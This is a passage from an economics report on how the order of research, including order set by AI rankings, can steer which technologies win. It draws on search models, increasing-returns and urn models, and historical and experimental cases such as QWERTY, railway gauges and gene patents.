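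Weitzman gives each box a *reservation price*. Imagine that you already have a sure reward of z, and can either keep it or pay to open one more box. If z is small, opening the box is worthwhile, and if z is large, it isn't. The reservation price is the z at which you would be indifferent. If opening a box takes no time, it is the value of z that solves

c = average of max(x − z, 0)

where c is the cost of opening the box and x is the uncertain reward. The right-hand side is the average improvement over z, counting cases with no improvement as zero.

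The best strategy is to always open the closed box with the highest reservation price, and to stop once the best reward found so far exceeds the reservation price of every closed box. Each price depends only on its own box, so the searcher doesn't have to work through every possible sequence.

Weitzman illustrates this with a company that could develop two processes, alpha and omega, to make a product more cheaply. Alpha costs 15 to develop, takes one period, and then saves either 100 or 55, with equal chances. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 but otherwise saves nothing. The interest rate is 10% per period. On its own, alpha is worth 55.5 and omega only 19.7, so most people would start with alpha.

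But starting with omega is worth more on average, 56.3 compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha. The company can skip alpha if omega works and still turn to it if omega fails. Allowing for the delays, omega's reservation price is about 58 and alpha's is about 56. A reservation price does not depend on how bad the low outcomes are, because a searcher opens a box in the hope of a result good enough to end the search. Weitzman's rule therefore tends to favour long shots with large rewards.

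The two orders are worth almost the same to the company, but the order affects which technology it is likely to end up using. If it starts with alpha, it stops half the time because alpha saves 100. Otherwise it goes on to omega, which succeeds one time in five, so the company ends up using omega in 10% of cases. Starting with omega raises the expected value by less than 1% but doubles that share to 20%.

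The difference is larger if the end state includes what the company knows. There is a 50% chance that the company never investigates omega if it starts with alpha, and a 20% chance that it never investigates alpha if it starts with omega. A perfectly rational searcher would leave these gaps too.

Weitzman warns that the rule depends heavily on his assumptions that one box reveals nothing about another, that the searcher can't open several at once, and that the searcher can't use a box without opening it. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, shows that dropping the last assumption can change both the best order and the point at which to stop. Still, the reason for stopping is quite general. Once something works, another project is worth only the improvement it might bring.

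### Search guided by AI rankings

Agrawal and colleagues adapted Weitzman's model to searches in which AI predicts what will work. Their main example is a company looking for a drug that binds to a particular protein. A predictive model gives every candidate a probability of success, q. Every test costs the same amount, c, and the first success is worth 1. The company tests candidates from the most to the least likely. It stops when one succeeds or when the next candidate's q is below c, and leaves the rest of the list untested.

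The chance of finding something is 1 minus the chance that every candidate tested fails. The average number of tests is the sum of the chances of reaching each position in the ranking without a success. If better predictions raise the chance of having succeeded by each position the company would test, the search is more likely to succeed and needs fewer tests on average. Agrawal and colleagues call this "better, faster, cheaper" innovation. More accurate predictions can also shorten the list, because the company can rule out candidates it would otherwise have tried.

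Their basic model treats all successes as equally good. This is a sensible simplification for studying productivity, but it means the model doesn't distinguish which candidate won. An example with three projects shows what this leaves out.

Projects A, B and C have success chances of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Whether one works has no bearing on whether another does, and the laboratory stops at the first success. In the order ABC, A wins half the time. B wins if A fails and B works, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. C wins only if both others fail and it works, with a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.09. The same calculation for the reverse order gives:

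| Result | Order ABC | Order CBA |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds first | 50% | 21% |
| B succeeds first | 20% | 28% |
| C succeeds first | 9% | 30% |
| None succeeds | 21% | 21% |

The chance of finding something is 79% in either order. The order ABC is faster, averaging 1.8 projects instead of 2.12, which saves about eight months if each project takes two years. It also raises the chance of ending up with A from 21% to 50%, so someone who looked only at speed and success rate would wrongly conclude that the better ranking had only accelerated the research. The total variation distance between the two orders is 0.29, and no other pair of orders for these three projects is further apart.

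We can imagine 100 histories, each with a fixed set of projects that would work. In 21 of them nothing works, and in 44 exactly one project does, so the order can't change the winner. In the other 35, at least two would work, and the laboratory finds whichever of those it tries first. Switching from ABC to CBA changes the winner from A to B in 14 of these histories, from A to C in 15, and from B to C in 6. A therefore wins in 29 fewer histories, which gives the 0.29.

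Order therefore changes what the search finds only when more than one candidate would work. If all three were certain to work, the laboratory would always find the first one it tried, and orders that started with different candidates would be at the maximum distance of 1. If each had a 1% chance, two or more would work in only about 3 histories out of 10,000, and the order would hardly matter. But a list of 1,000 such candidates would contain about ten that work, and the ranking would largely determine which of them the laboratory found. AI systems that search huge numbers of compounds may often work with lists like this.

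Two advisers who agree on each project's chance of success could still recommend opposite orders if their cost estimates differ slightly. When all successes are worth the same amount R, Weitzman's reservation price is R − c/p, where c is the project's cost and p is its chance of success. Suppose a success is worth 100. If every project costs 6, the prices for A, B and C are 88, 85 and 80, so the best order is ABC. If A costs 10, B costs 6 and C costs 3, the prices are 80, 85 and 90, so the best order is CBA.

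The laboratory could avoid all this by testing A, B and C at the same time, since it would then learn the same things whatever the ranking. Agrawal and colleagues find that this makes sense when tests are slow, because waiting for each result before starting the next test takes too long. When tests are fast, testing one at a time is more profitable, because the company can stop as soon as something works. They suggest that better AI predictions could encourage companies to invest in faster tests and switch to testing one at a time. If so, companies would get through their lists faster but also stop partway more often, and the order matters most when they stop partway.

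Other laboratories may test what this one leaves untested. If the laboratory works in the order ABC, there is a 70% chance that it never tests C, because it reaches C only if A and B both fail. If somebody else tests C within twenty years in four out of five such cases, the chance that C remains untested falls to 14%. Multiple discovery could therefore make premise 1 largely true. But other laboratories have less reason to test C once A works. In an extension of Agrawal and colleagues' model to several competitors, one competitor's success ends the search for everyone. Even if another laboratory later finds that C works, it will be offering C to people who already have A.

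## How an early lead can decide which technology wins

Once doctors have treatment A, a second treatment that works equally well may never catch on. Doctors have learned how to use A, and each one who prescribes it makes it a little easier for the next to do the same. Economists say an option has *increasing returns* when it becomes more attractive as more people choose it. Increasing returns are a problem for premise 2, which holds that whether anyone takes up a project's results does not depend on what came before.

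### Arthur's model

The economist Brian Arthur built the best-known model of this process. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) begins with an island where everyone gets a car at about the same time and there is no rule about which side of the road to use. At first people drive on both sides. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, joining it is safer, and eventually everyone does. The drivers had no preference for either side, so nobody could have predicted the winner from their preferences, and an event as small as a dog running into the road might have decided it.

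In the model, technologies A and B compete to replace an outdated one. Half of the adopters prefer A and half prefer B. Each keeps the old equipment until it wears out, then picks whichever technology offers the higher payoff at that moment and stays with it. The payoff depends on the adopter's preference and on how many others have already chosen the same technology. Arthur imagines an observer who knows all of this except when each adopter's equipment will wear out, so the observer doesn't know the order in which they will choose.

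Advice on the order of research can change who chooses a technology first. Suppose a long list of laboratories is waiting for money from one funder. Each needs a method for growing eye cells, and half have equipment that suits method A while half have equipment that suits method B. If the funder follows an AI system's ranking of their projects, the ranking determines which laboratories choose a method first.

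Suppose each laboratory values whichever of methods A and B suits it at 10 and the other at 8. Each earlier laboratory that chose a method adds 0.5 to that method's value, because the laboratory publishes protocols and trains staff whom others can hire. While the two methods have similar numbers of users, every laboratory picks the one that suits it. Each new laboratory therefore raises or lowers A's lead (its users minus B's) by one. If the ranking has nothing to do with equipment, each step is like a coin toss, and the lead follows a *random walk*.

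The walk continues until one method leads by 5. When A leads by 4, its extra users add 2 to its value, which cancels a B laboratory's preference for B. (We assume that a laboratory facing a tie picks the method that suits it.) When A leads by 5, its extra users add 2.5, so even a B laboratory does better with A. Its choice raises the lead to 6, and every later laboratory chooses A too. The same happens for B if it gets 5 ahead. These two points are *absorbing barriers*, because a walk that reaches one never comes back. If the list is long enough, the walk is certain to reach one of them, which takes 25 laboratories on average.

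A's chance of winning is its distance from B's barrier divided by 10, the distance between the barriers. When the methods are level, that is 5/10, or 50%. If the AI system ranks two A laboratories first, A starts with a lead of 2 and its chance rises to 7/10, or 70%. If the system ranks two B laboratories first, A's chance is 30%. A system that might do either has a steering power of 0.4, even if it has no information about the methods and favours those laboratories because their projects are cheap.

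Suppose there are only ten laboratories, five of each type. If the five A laboratories go first, A leads by five and the other five choose A as well. If the five B laboratories go first, all ten end up using B. If the types alternate, each method gets five users. The funder supports the same ten laboratories in each case, but the order determines how many use each method.

### When the effect is weak

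These results depend on how much each earlier user adds. If each adds only 0.04 instead of 0.5, a method needs 51 more users than its rival before everyone chooses it. Ranking two A laboratories first then raises A's chance of winning from 50% to 53/102, or about 52%. It would also take an average of 2,601 laboratories for either method to win, more than many fields have.

Simulations of Arthur's model in *Competing Technologies* (2010) show a similar effect. With 10,000 adopters, one technology always took over at the original strength of feedback, but often neither did when the feedback was half as strong. Halving the feedback doubles the distance to the barriers, which makes the average wait to reach one about four times as long.

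Arthur also notes that both technologies can survive if the benefits of experience level off. In the eye-cell example, suppose that earlier users can never add more than 1.5 to a method's value. That is less than the gap of 2 between a laboratory's preferred method and the other one, so no laboratory ever switches, and the order has no lasting effect on the methods' shares.

Early advice matters more in this model mainly because later advice usually comes after the contest has been decided. If the methods are still level after 100 laboratories, putting two A laboratories next has the same effect as putting them first. But with barriers at 5, fewer than 1% of contests are still undecided by then.

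### Four consequences of increasing returns

Arthur identifies four properties of choice under increasing returns:

- The outcome may be *inefficient*. The winner can be worse than the loser would have been, even though every adopter made a sensible choice.
- The outcome is *inflexible*, because small incentives stop working. Once A leads by 25, a B laboratory gains 10.5 more from A than from B, so a subsidy of 1 for B achieves nothing.
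- The outcome is *unpredictable*. Someone who knows every preference and payoff can work out the odds, but not which technology will win.
- The process is *non-ergodic*, which means that chance events at the start do not average out. Different orders of adopters can lead to different long-run market shares.

Non-ergodicity is the one that matters most for outcome neutrality. It can occur without inefficiency, for example when A and B are equally good.

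For lock-in to be inefficient, the rejected technology must also be one that would have been worth more if adopted as widely. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) gives an example in which everyone has the same preferences. Technology A is worth 10 to the first adopter and gains 1 with every ten adoptions, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. The first adopter picks A, which raises A's value, so nobody ever picks B. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if everyone had chosen it.

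These adopters are all alike, so their order makes no difference, but the order of research still could. If B had been ready early enough to gather just over 20 users before A existed, B would have been worth more than 10 to the next adopter, and no one would have adopted A.

Arthur warns that a subsidy big enough to bring back the losing technology may drive out the winner. In simulations from *Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories* (2009), forcing adopters away from one technology likewise led them to lock in to the other.

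With constant returns, by contrast, a method's value doesn't depend on how many laboratories already use it, so each laboratory chooses the method that suits it. After 10,000 laboratories have chosen, A is typically about 100 laboratories ahead or behind, which puts its share within about half a percentage point of 50%. Putting two laboratories that prefer A at the front of the order raises its expected share by only 0.01 percentage points.

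Diminishing returns keep early leads small. Suppose each earlier user *lowers* a method's value by 0.5, perhaps because laboratories compete for a scarce ingredient. Once A leads by 5, both types choose B and the lead shrinks. Arthur calls these limits *reflecting barriers*. After 1,000 laboratories have chosen, each method has between 49.75% and 50.25% of the users, whatever order they chose in. Arthur gives the real-world example of hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as it spreads because good dam sites run out.

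Premise 2 is therefore reasonable for technologies with constant or diminishing returns. Anyone who relies on it should check which kind of returns a technology has, because the same advice can change A's chance of winning by 20 percentage points in one case and hardly at all in another.

### The Pólya urn

The Pólya urn shows that early events can have lasting effects even without a point of no return like the one in Arthur's model. The urn again starts with one maroon ball and one brown ball, but each draw now adds a ball of the colour drawn instead of the other colour. We can think of each ball as a laboratory and its colour as the method it uses, with each new laboratory copying the method of an existing one chosen at random.

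The share of maroon balls eventually settles, but it can settle anywhere. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final share between 0% and 100% is equally likely. The expected final share always equals the current share. If 60 of 100 balls are maroon, the next ball is maroon with probability 0.6, so the expected share after that draw is 60.6/101, which is still 60%. Later draws also leave the expected share unchanged.

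This makes it easy to calculate what an adviser gains by choosing one draw. If the adviser makes the first draw maroon, the urn holds two maroon balls and one brown, and the expected final share of maroon rises from 50% to 67%. If the adviser instead waits until the 99th draw, and the urn happens to hold 50 balls of each colour by then, making that draw maroon raises the expected share from 50% to 51/101, or about 50.5%.

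The expected share understates the importance of the late draw. Maroon's chance of ending up with a majority rises from 50% to 75% if the adviser chooses the first draw, and to about 54% if the adviser chooses the 99th. The effect of a single choice still shrinks as the number of users grows, whereas in Arthur's model the same choice keeps its full effect as long as the contest is level, then suddenly loses it.

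An adviser can steer this process by choosing the first draw, because that choice changes the number of balls of each colour in the urn, and every later draw depends on those numbers. This is true even though the urn is phat-dependent in Page's sense, meaning that only the numbers matter and rearranging a fixed set of draws would make no difference.

The ten laboratories work in a similar way. Each looks only at how many users the two methods have, not at who came first. Changing the order of the laboratories changes what they choose, because they respond to what others have already done. If all ten had committed to a method in advance, their order would not affect the totals.

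### Stronger and weaker feedback

The Pólya urn lies on the boundary between processes that end in monopoly and processes in which early history stops mattering. If technology A has 80% of users, the next adopter in a Pólya urn chooses A with probability 80%, so on average A's share stays the same. If the probability of choosing a technology is instead proportional to the square of its number of users, the next adopter chooses A with probability 94%, and A's share tends to rise. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* calls this result a "random monopoly" because one technology eventually gains almost every new adopter, but which one depends on chance.

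If the pull grows only with the square root of the number of users, A attracts just 67% of new adopters and its share falls towards one half. *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (2023) shows how to calculate the long-run shares in such processes, which do not depend on the starting point or early events. An adviser who knew only that users attract more users could not tell whether an early lead would grow, persist or fade.

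An early lead can decide which technology wins even if neither technology improves with use. *On "Badly Behaved" Dynamics* (Dosi and Kaniovski, 1994) models adopters who know little about either option, ask an odd number of existing users what they use, and follow the majority. If A has 80% of users and each newcomer asks three of them, about 90% of newcomers choose A. One option ends up with the whole market, and it is more likely to be the one that started with more users. If newcomers follow the minority instead, perhaps because they want variety, the market settles at an even split. Laboratories that choose methods by asking colleagues could therefore settle permanently on one method even if both are equally good.

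How easily a technology's lead can be reversed depends on the number of existing users as well as their share. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) explains that when a process starts with very few users, early chance events can send it towards either outcome, whereas a large population's starting share largely determines the outcome. A lead of 6 users to 4 is much easier to reverse than a lead of 6,000 to 4,000, though the shares are the same. An adviser therefore has the most influence when methods are new, which is also when there is the least evidence about which is better.

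### Whether foresight and profit undo a bad lead

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think that people usually find ways to avoid harmful lock-in. Liebowitz and Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, distinguish three degrees of path dependence. Suppose doctors mainly use drug A because it came first:

- In *first-degree* path dependence, the early choice lasts but does no harm. Drug B would have been no better.
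- In *second-degree* path dependence, B turns out to be better, but nobody could have known this when doctors settled on A. They may regret the choice, but it was reasonable given what they knew.
- In *third-degree* path dependence, people could have known that B was better and had a feasible way to get it, then or later, but still ended up with A.

Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the first two are common. They doubt that the third is, because someone could make money by preventing a known and avoidable loss. They rework Arthur's example, in which the payoffs start at 10 and 4, as a competition between two towns for firms. A landowner in town B can offer the first firms cheap leases and recover the cost from later arrivals. If 100 firms come, the payoffs total 1,450 in town A and 1,750 in town B, so the landowner in B can afford to offer more. (Liebowitz and Margolis give 2,090 for B,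 apparently because they counted eleven groups of ten firms there and only ten in A.) A patent owner can do the same by selling below cost at first.

Foresight could also lead adopters to B even if no one owns it. If everyone knows the payoffs and expects 100 adopters, they can all see that B will be better and choose it from the start. In a later encyclopedia entry, Liebowitz and Margolis (1998) add that the example works only because B starts out worse and improves faster. They think rival standards are more likely to gain about equally from each new user.

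These are strong objections to the claim that markets often get stuck with bad technologies. They are weaker as a defence of outcome neutrality, which fails even in the first degree if a different order would have led doctors to use B. Two equally good drugs may both have owners willing to spend money on early users, and an early lead could still decide between them. But when one option is clearly better and someone can profit from promoting it, the objections support premise 2, because that option wins in any order and the advice affects only how soon.

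Research often fails to meet those conditions. Nobody knows how well an untested method will work, and the order of projects affects who finds out. Douglas Puffert, an economic historian, similarly replies to Liebowitz and Margolis that the cases that interest supporters of path dependence typically involve imperfect foresight. He cites Kenneth Arrow, who wrote that Arthur's approach applies specifically where people base their expectations on limited information. Many scientific methods also have no owner who could subsidise early users. Liebowitz and Margolis are themselves less confident outside markets, where they say poor solutions "might have considerable permanence".

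Foresight can even make lock-in worse. If the value of a standard depends on how many people will use it later, adopters have to guess what others will do. Arthur points out that such expectations can be self-fulfilling even when they have little basis. A published AI ranking could have this effect if each laboratory expected the others to follow it, even if none thought the ranking was good.

### Increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient

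Page shows that order can matter without increasing returns, and that increasing returns don't guarantee that it matters, so an adviser can't settle the question by checking for them. He defines returns in an urn as increasing when drawing a colour makes that colour more likely on the next draw.

The square-root example above shows that increasing returns are not enough for an early lead to decide the winner. Each new user of A makes the next adopter more likely to choose A, yet the market still ends up evenly split. Page's own example is an urn in which both colours have increasing returns, but brown's are so much stronger that its share always approaches 100%. He thinks petrol cars probably won in this way and would win again if we could rerun history. When one option's advantage grows that much faster, a small early lead for the other only delays the result.

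To show that increasing returns are not necessary either, Page uses an urn that starts with one ball in each of four colours. Drawing red adds a maroon ball, and drawing maroon adds a red one. Green and brown are paired in the same way. If the first ball drawn is red, red becomes less likely on the next draw, because its share falls from 1/4 to 1/5. But red and maroon now make up three of the five balls. If we count them as one colour, and green and brown as another, this is an ordinary Pólya urn, so that first draw raises the red-maroon pair's expected final share from 50% to 60%.

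This may describe research better than the ordinary urn model does. A laboratory has little reason to repeat a discovery, so finishing a project makes an identical one less likely. But it may make related projects more likely. For example, a new drug can create demand for a test that identifies which patients it will help, and the test then makes further work on similar drugs easier. An early choice can still permanently favour one family of projects over another, even though no single project has increasing returns.

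Page traces lasting effects mainly to options that hinder each other, like the competing projects in his model of approvals. In an example from his earlier draft, five people can each buy two kinds of keyboard, priced at 5 each. Person 1 values either kind at 2, person 2 at 4, and so on up to 10 for person 5. Each sale of one kind makes that kind worth 2 more to everyone else. Persons 3, 4 and 5 are willing to buy both kinds from the start, and their purchases make both worth buying for the other two. All five eventually own both kinds, whichever sold first.

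Suppose that a sale adds nothing to the same kind but makes the other kind worth 2 less. If persons 3, 4 and 5 all buy the first kind, the second is worth at most 4 to anyone, so nobody buys it. If they start with the second kind, nobody buys the first. The effect lasts because each sale lowers the value of the other kind. In research, a method may lose out simply because a laboratory has the money, time or space for only one of two. Laboratories with enough for both may well end up using both, whichever they acquire first.

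## How often early choices have lasted in technology

Models can show that an early lead might decide which technology wins, but not how often this happens. Historians have described several technologies that seem to have won this way, but these case histories are the weakest evidence because nobody can check what would have happened if another option had led. Statistical studies are stronger because they compare many firms or genes that started out differently. Experimenters can go further and run the same contest several times, but only with low stakes and simple choices.

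### The QWERTY keyboard

The standard example of a lasting early choice is the QWERTY keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David traces it to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who built an early typewriter. Each key swung a metal bar up against the paper, and bars struck in quick succession tended to jam, so Sholes rearranged the keys until this happened less often. The arms maker Remington took over production in 1873 but had little success at first. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines.

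Competitors soon sold typewriters without typebars. Some used a layout called Ideal, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of these machines began to offer QWERTY as well. David attributes this to touch typing, which instructors in the late 1880s taught on Remington's keyboard. Offices bought machines that trained typists could use, and typists learned the layout they expected to find in offices. Manufacturers adapted to the typists because keys were cheap to change and typists could not easily retrain.

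It is less clear that a better keyboard lost. David cites US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which typists who switched to a layout August Dvorak had patented in the 1930s gained enough speed to repay the cost of retraining within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis found such experiments unreliable. Puffert reports that Liebowitz and Margolis prefer studies giving Dvorak's layout an advantage of 2% to 6% at most, while the ergonomics expert Donald Norman estimates about 10%. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, add that Dvorak, who stood to earn licence fees, ran a 1944 Navy study himself. A US government trial with 20 typists in 1956 found no case for switching.

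Galbraith and Kay also deny that QWERTY was an accident. Sholes could not keep all the bars apart, so he gave neighbouring bars to letters that rarely occur together in English. In a book of 145,000 words by Mark Twain, neighbouring bars would have been used one after the other only 146 times with QWERTY, compared with 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout. This is good evidence that Sholes chose well for his machine. But by about 1900 a different typewriter design was taking over, and the spacing of the bars mattered much less. QWERTY's persistence therefore still fits Puffert's description of path dependence, in which a choice made for temporary reasons lasts after those reasons have gone.

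Galbraith and Kay reply that QWERTY has survived on its merits. They argue that it lets typists alternate hands, which is faster, and that people rarely rearrange their computer keyboards even though software lets them. But the comparison of layouts uses only fifteen common letter combinations, and people who change layouts with software still have to relearn how to type.

The dispute has mostly been about whether QWERTY is inefficient. Puffert thinks Liebowitz and Margolis are right that switching would cost more than it gained. Outcome neutrality depends instead on whether we would now use another layout if typing teachers had started with one. Liebowitz and Margolis suggest that manufacturers could have trained typists on rival keyboards, but they give no evidence that any did so when it mattered. David's account of how QWERTY won is therefore plausible, though not proven.

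### Railways, reactors and farms

Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, is a better case because railways began separately in many regions. The engineer George Stephenson gained his early experience on a coal tramway with a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches, and he used the same gauge for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830. Other builders copied that line, and over half of the world's railway routes now use its gauge. A rival team for the Liverpool contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Puffert argues that if that team had won, or if Stephenson had trained on almost any other tramway, the world's railways would have developed differently.

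A railway company has to fit replacement track to its existing trains and new trains to its existing track. It also gains from using the same gauge as its neighbours, because their trains can then run straight through. Many engineers would choose a broader gauge if they could start again, but they don't think the improvement is worth the cost of conversion.

A region's gauge depended on who built its first railway and when. From the late 1830s, builders had trouble fitting more powerful engines onto Stephenson's gauge, so several regions chose broader ones. Better engine designs soon removed most of the broader gauges' advantage. By the 1860s, narrow gauges had become attractive because they allowed sharper curves through mountains, and other regions chose them. North America had six gauges in wide use by the 1870s.

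Some of these differences in gauge disappeared once people wanted to travel between regions. North American companies merged or cooperated, and quickly settled on one standard. Spain has kept its own gauge, deterred by the estimated cost of changing it, about $5 billion. Puffert finds that every region with a single gauge settled on one of the earliest gauges. Foresight and the pursuit of profit could reduce the number of gauges, but they did not lead to a new and better one.

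The case closest to the order of research is the nuclear reactor. Most civilian reactors use ordinary water as a coolant, a design that engineers adapted from submarines. According to Puffert's summary of work by the economist Robin Cowan, this *light-water* design came into civilian use quickly because demonstrating a peaceful use of nuclear technology was politically valuable during the Cold War, and this mattered more than finding the most efficient design. Engineers learned more about light-water reactors with each one they built, which made the design the sensible choice for the next. Cowan argued that other designs might have turned out better with the same amount of development, but they never got it, so we don't know whether they would have. This difficulty is common in such cases because the early choice also determines which option people learn about.

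Cowan and Gunby found a more local kind of lock-in among farmers. Some control pests with chemicals, while others use *integrated pest management*, which relies partly on insects that eat the pests. Pesticide drifting from neighbouring farms can make integrated pest management impossible, and the helpful insects also spread from farm to farm. Farmers therefore do best to copy their neighbours, and a district can get stuck with either method even if the other is better. Neighbouring farms would have to agree to give up chemicals together. Districts do sometimes change methods when a new pest arrives or the old ones become resistant to the chemicals.

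The clearest evidence of a costly early choice comes from Britain's coal railways, which used small, old-fashioned wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. Puffert reports an estimate by the historian Peter Scott that larger, modern wagons owned by the railways would have cut operating costs by about 56%. Another historian, Van Vleck, argued that small wagons suited customers who wanted small deliveries, but Scott found few such customers. Many of the small wagons belonged to the coal mines, and the railways would have saved little until most of these wagons were gone. Regulations also required the railways to either carry the old wagons or compensate their owners. The wagons disappeared only after the government nationalised both the mines and the railways.

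### What share of early leads last

We can't tell from these cases how often early choices last, because historians pick cases where something lasted. Hardly anyone writes about the Ideal keyboard, though it also had early commercial success. David wrote that his story "does not establish how much of the world works this way", though he believed there were many more examples.

Estimating what share of early leaders last requires a list that includes the ones that failed. Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis's *Pioneer Advantage* (1993) does something like this for brands, tracing about 500 of them in 50 product categories. Almost half of the pioneers failed. Earlier studies had reported better results for pioneers, partly because they left out firms that had not survived. Companies that led early in a market's growth did much better than pioneers, but on average they entered 13 years later.

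The figure doesn't apply directly to technologies, since a new brand can take over a market while the technology stays the same. But it does suggest that being first is different from having an early lead, so an adviser who gets a drug tested first doesn't by that alone give it many users.

In video recorders, for example, Sony began selling Betamax more than a year before JVC brought out VHS, yet VHS won. Puffert gives several reasons. JVC shared its system with other large manufacturers, and its tapes were long enough to record an American football game, which Sony's at first were not. Suppliers and shops then backed VHS because they saw others doing so, and video rental shops later stocked more films for it. The lead VHS built this way proved decisive, despite Betamax's early start.

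### Patents for clean and dirty cars

In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016), Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues study patents across the car industry rather than a single famous case. Their data cover 80 countries over several decades. They compare "clean" patents, for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles, with "dirty" patents for combustion engines. To focus on valuable inventions, they count only those that a firm had patented in Europe, Japan and the United States.

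The study predicts how many clean patents a firm will apply for each year from the previous year's fuel prices and the stock of earlier clean and dirty inventions. Firms with more clean patents tended to produce more clean patents later, and the same was true of dirty patents. A firm was also more likely to work on clean technology if its inventors lived in countries where other firms were doing so.

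The model that Aghion and colleagues use does not guarantee this result. In it, a firm with good combustion engines sells more cars, so it gains more from improving them. But each improvement is worth less because the engines are already good. The first effect is stronger only when buyers readily switch between clean and dirty cars.

However, a firm's patents may merely reflect its lasting strengths. A company with excellent electrical engineers might keep inventing parts for electric cars even if its earlier patents made no difference. The evidence on fuel prices is less open to this objection. Car makers sell in different mixes of countries, so a fuel tax in one country affects some firms more than others. Firms that faced higher fuel prices shifted from dirty to clean inventions. Past work therefore seems to push firms towards more of the same, but a change in prices can still redirect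 them. Aghion and colleagues simulate how far carbon taxes would have to rise for clean technology to overtake dirty. Past work thus constrains firms less than early choices do in Arthur's model, where small incentives soon stop working.

### Genes that became free to use a year later

*Intellectual property rights and innovation* (Williams, 2012) studied something closer to an experiment, the race to read the human genome. The publicly funded Human Genome Project made its results free for anyone to use. The company Celera published its own draft in 2001 and then stopped. Celera charged for its data and required firms to negotiate a licence for any commercial product until the public project had read the same genes. This affected 1,682 genes, about 6% of the total. The restrictions ended by 2003, as everyone had known they would.

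By 2009 researchers had published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene, compared with 2.1 on each of the other genes from 2001. Available diagnostic tests used 3.0% of Celera's genes and 5.4% of the others. This gap arose partly because the public project had prioritized genes of known medical importance. Williams estimates that research and products were reduced by 20% to 30%, after allowing for how much scientists had published on each gene beforehand.

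The best evidence on timing comes from comparing Celera's genes with each other. The public project released 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003. Earlier publications did not predict which genes were released first, so comparing the two groups is a fair test of the effect of one extra year of restrictions. Research on each group increased in the year of its release, and the two groups soon had similar numbers of publications per year. But the genes released in 2003 remained less likely to have a known link to a disease or other trait through 2009, when the data ended.

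A gap that lasts at least six years does not necessarily show steering. The test from earlier in this report is whether the difference disappears when we compare the two groups a fixed time apart. Williams did essentially this, comparing the later group in each year with the earlier group one year before, and found no statistically significant difference. The later genes may have stayed a year behind. If so, the restriction slowed research rather than steering it, even though its effect was visible at every date.

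The match does not prove that the research was only delayed. Williams compared the share of genes with a known link, which could be the same in both groups even if researchers had found different kinds of links. Some researchers may also have moved from Celera's genes to free ones and stayed there, which would count as steering. Still, the study gives reason not to treat every lasting gap as a change in where research ends up.

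Williams mentions a similar study by Fiona Murray and colleagues on genetically engineered mice that the chemical company DuPont controlled. After the restrictions ended, citations to papers on these mice rose by 20% to 40% compared with citations to papers on other mice. Murray and colleagues also found that such restrictions reduced the diversity of experiments, which is harder to explain by delay alone.

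### Laboratory contests between platforms

In the late 2000s the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tried to reproduce the QWERTY problem in a laboratory. *More Evidence Against the QWERTY Effect* (Klein, 2009) quotes their reasons for using an experiment, which were that researchers know which option is inferior, control the size of its head start, and can repeat the contest. HKUST (2010), the university where Hossain worked, summed up the result as the market always choosing the better platform.

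In *Platform Selection in the Lab*, Heggedal and Helland (2014) repeated the experiment with the original software. Students played in groups of four, which we can think of as two buyers and two sellers. Each period, everyone paid a fee to use one of two platforms. Players did better when their platform had more players of the other type and fewer rivals of their own type. In one version, each player earned 9 points after fees if all four chose platform A, and 7 points if all four chose B. Only one platform was open for the first five periods, and players could choose freely for the next ten.

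Groups that started on the worse platform nearly always switched to the better one. In the last of each session's three contests, they chose the better one about 95% of the time on average.

Heggedal and Helland then changed only one payoff. They roughly doubled what a player on the worse platform earned, before fees, when that player had no competitor and faced both players from the other side, like the only seller in a market with two buyers. This did not change the best response to any choice the others might make, so in theory it should have made little difference. But after a bad start, an average of only 28% of players now chose the better platform. Players tended to repeat whatever had paid well before, and an occasional windfall was enough to keep them from settling on one platform.

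Starting on the worse platform also lowered the chance that a player chose the better one, by 9 percentage points with the original payoffs and 11 with the altered ones, holding other factors at their averages. The 9-point estimate is less certain. Even so, the groups that failed were unable to agree on a platform, rather than locked in to the worse one. In the last contest, 27% of players in the altered game changed platform from one period to the next, compared with 4% in the original.

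The experiment also made it fairly easy to leave the worse platform. The players could see from the payoffs which platform was better, and switching cost nothing beyond the usual fee. A laboratory that has trained its staff in one method and knows little about another has neither advantage. In *Dynamic coordination with switching costs*, Ballard and Boosey analyse a game in which two players don't know at first how to coordinate and must pay to change platform. Their model predicts that players stay where they are as long as they are optimistic enough that their platforms are compatible. When they are less optimistic, a lower switching cost makes them more likely to switch.

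### Parallel music markets

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts reported the most direct test of whether history would turn out the same way if it were rerun. They recruited 14,341 people to visit a website with 48 songs by unknown bands. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others were each placed in one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds had the same songs and started with no downloads, so the differences that developed between them came from chance and from people's responses to one another.

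Different songs became hits in different worlds. One song that ranked 26th among visitors who saw no download counts came first in one world and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could end up almost anywhere in the rankings. The worlds also differed more when the website listed the songs by popularity instead of scattering them across a grid.

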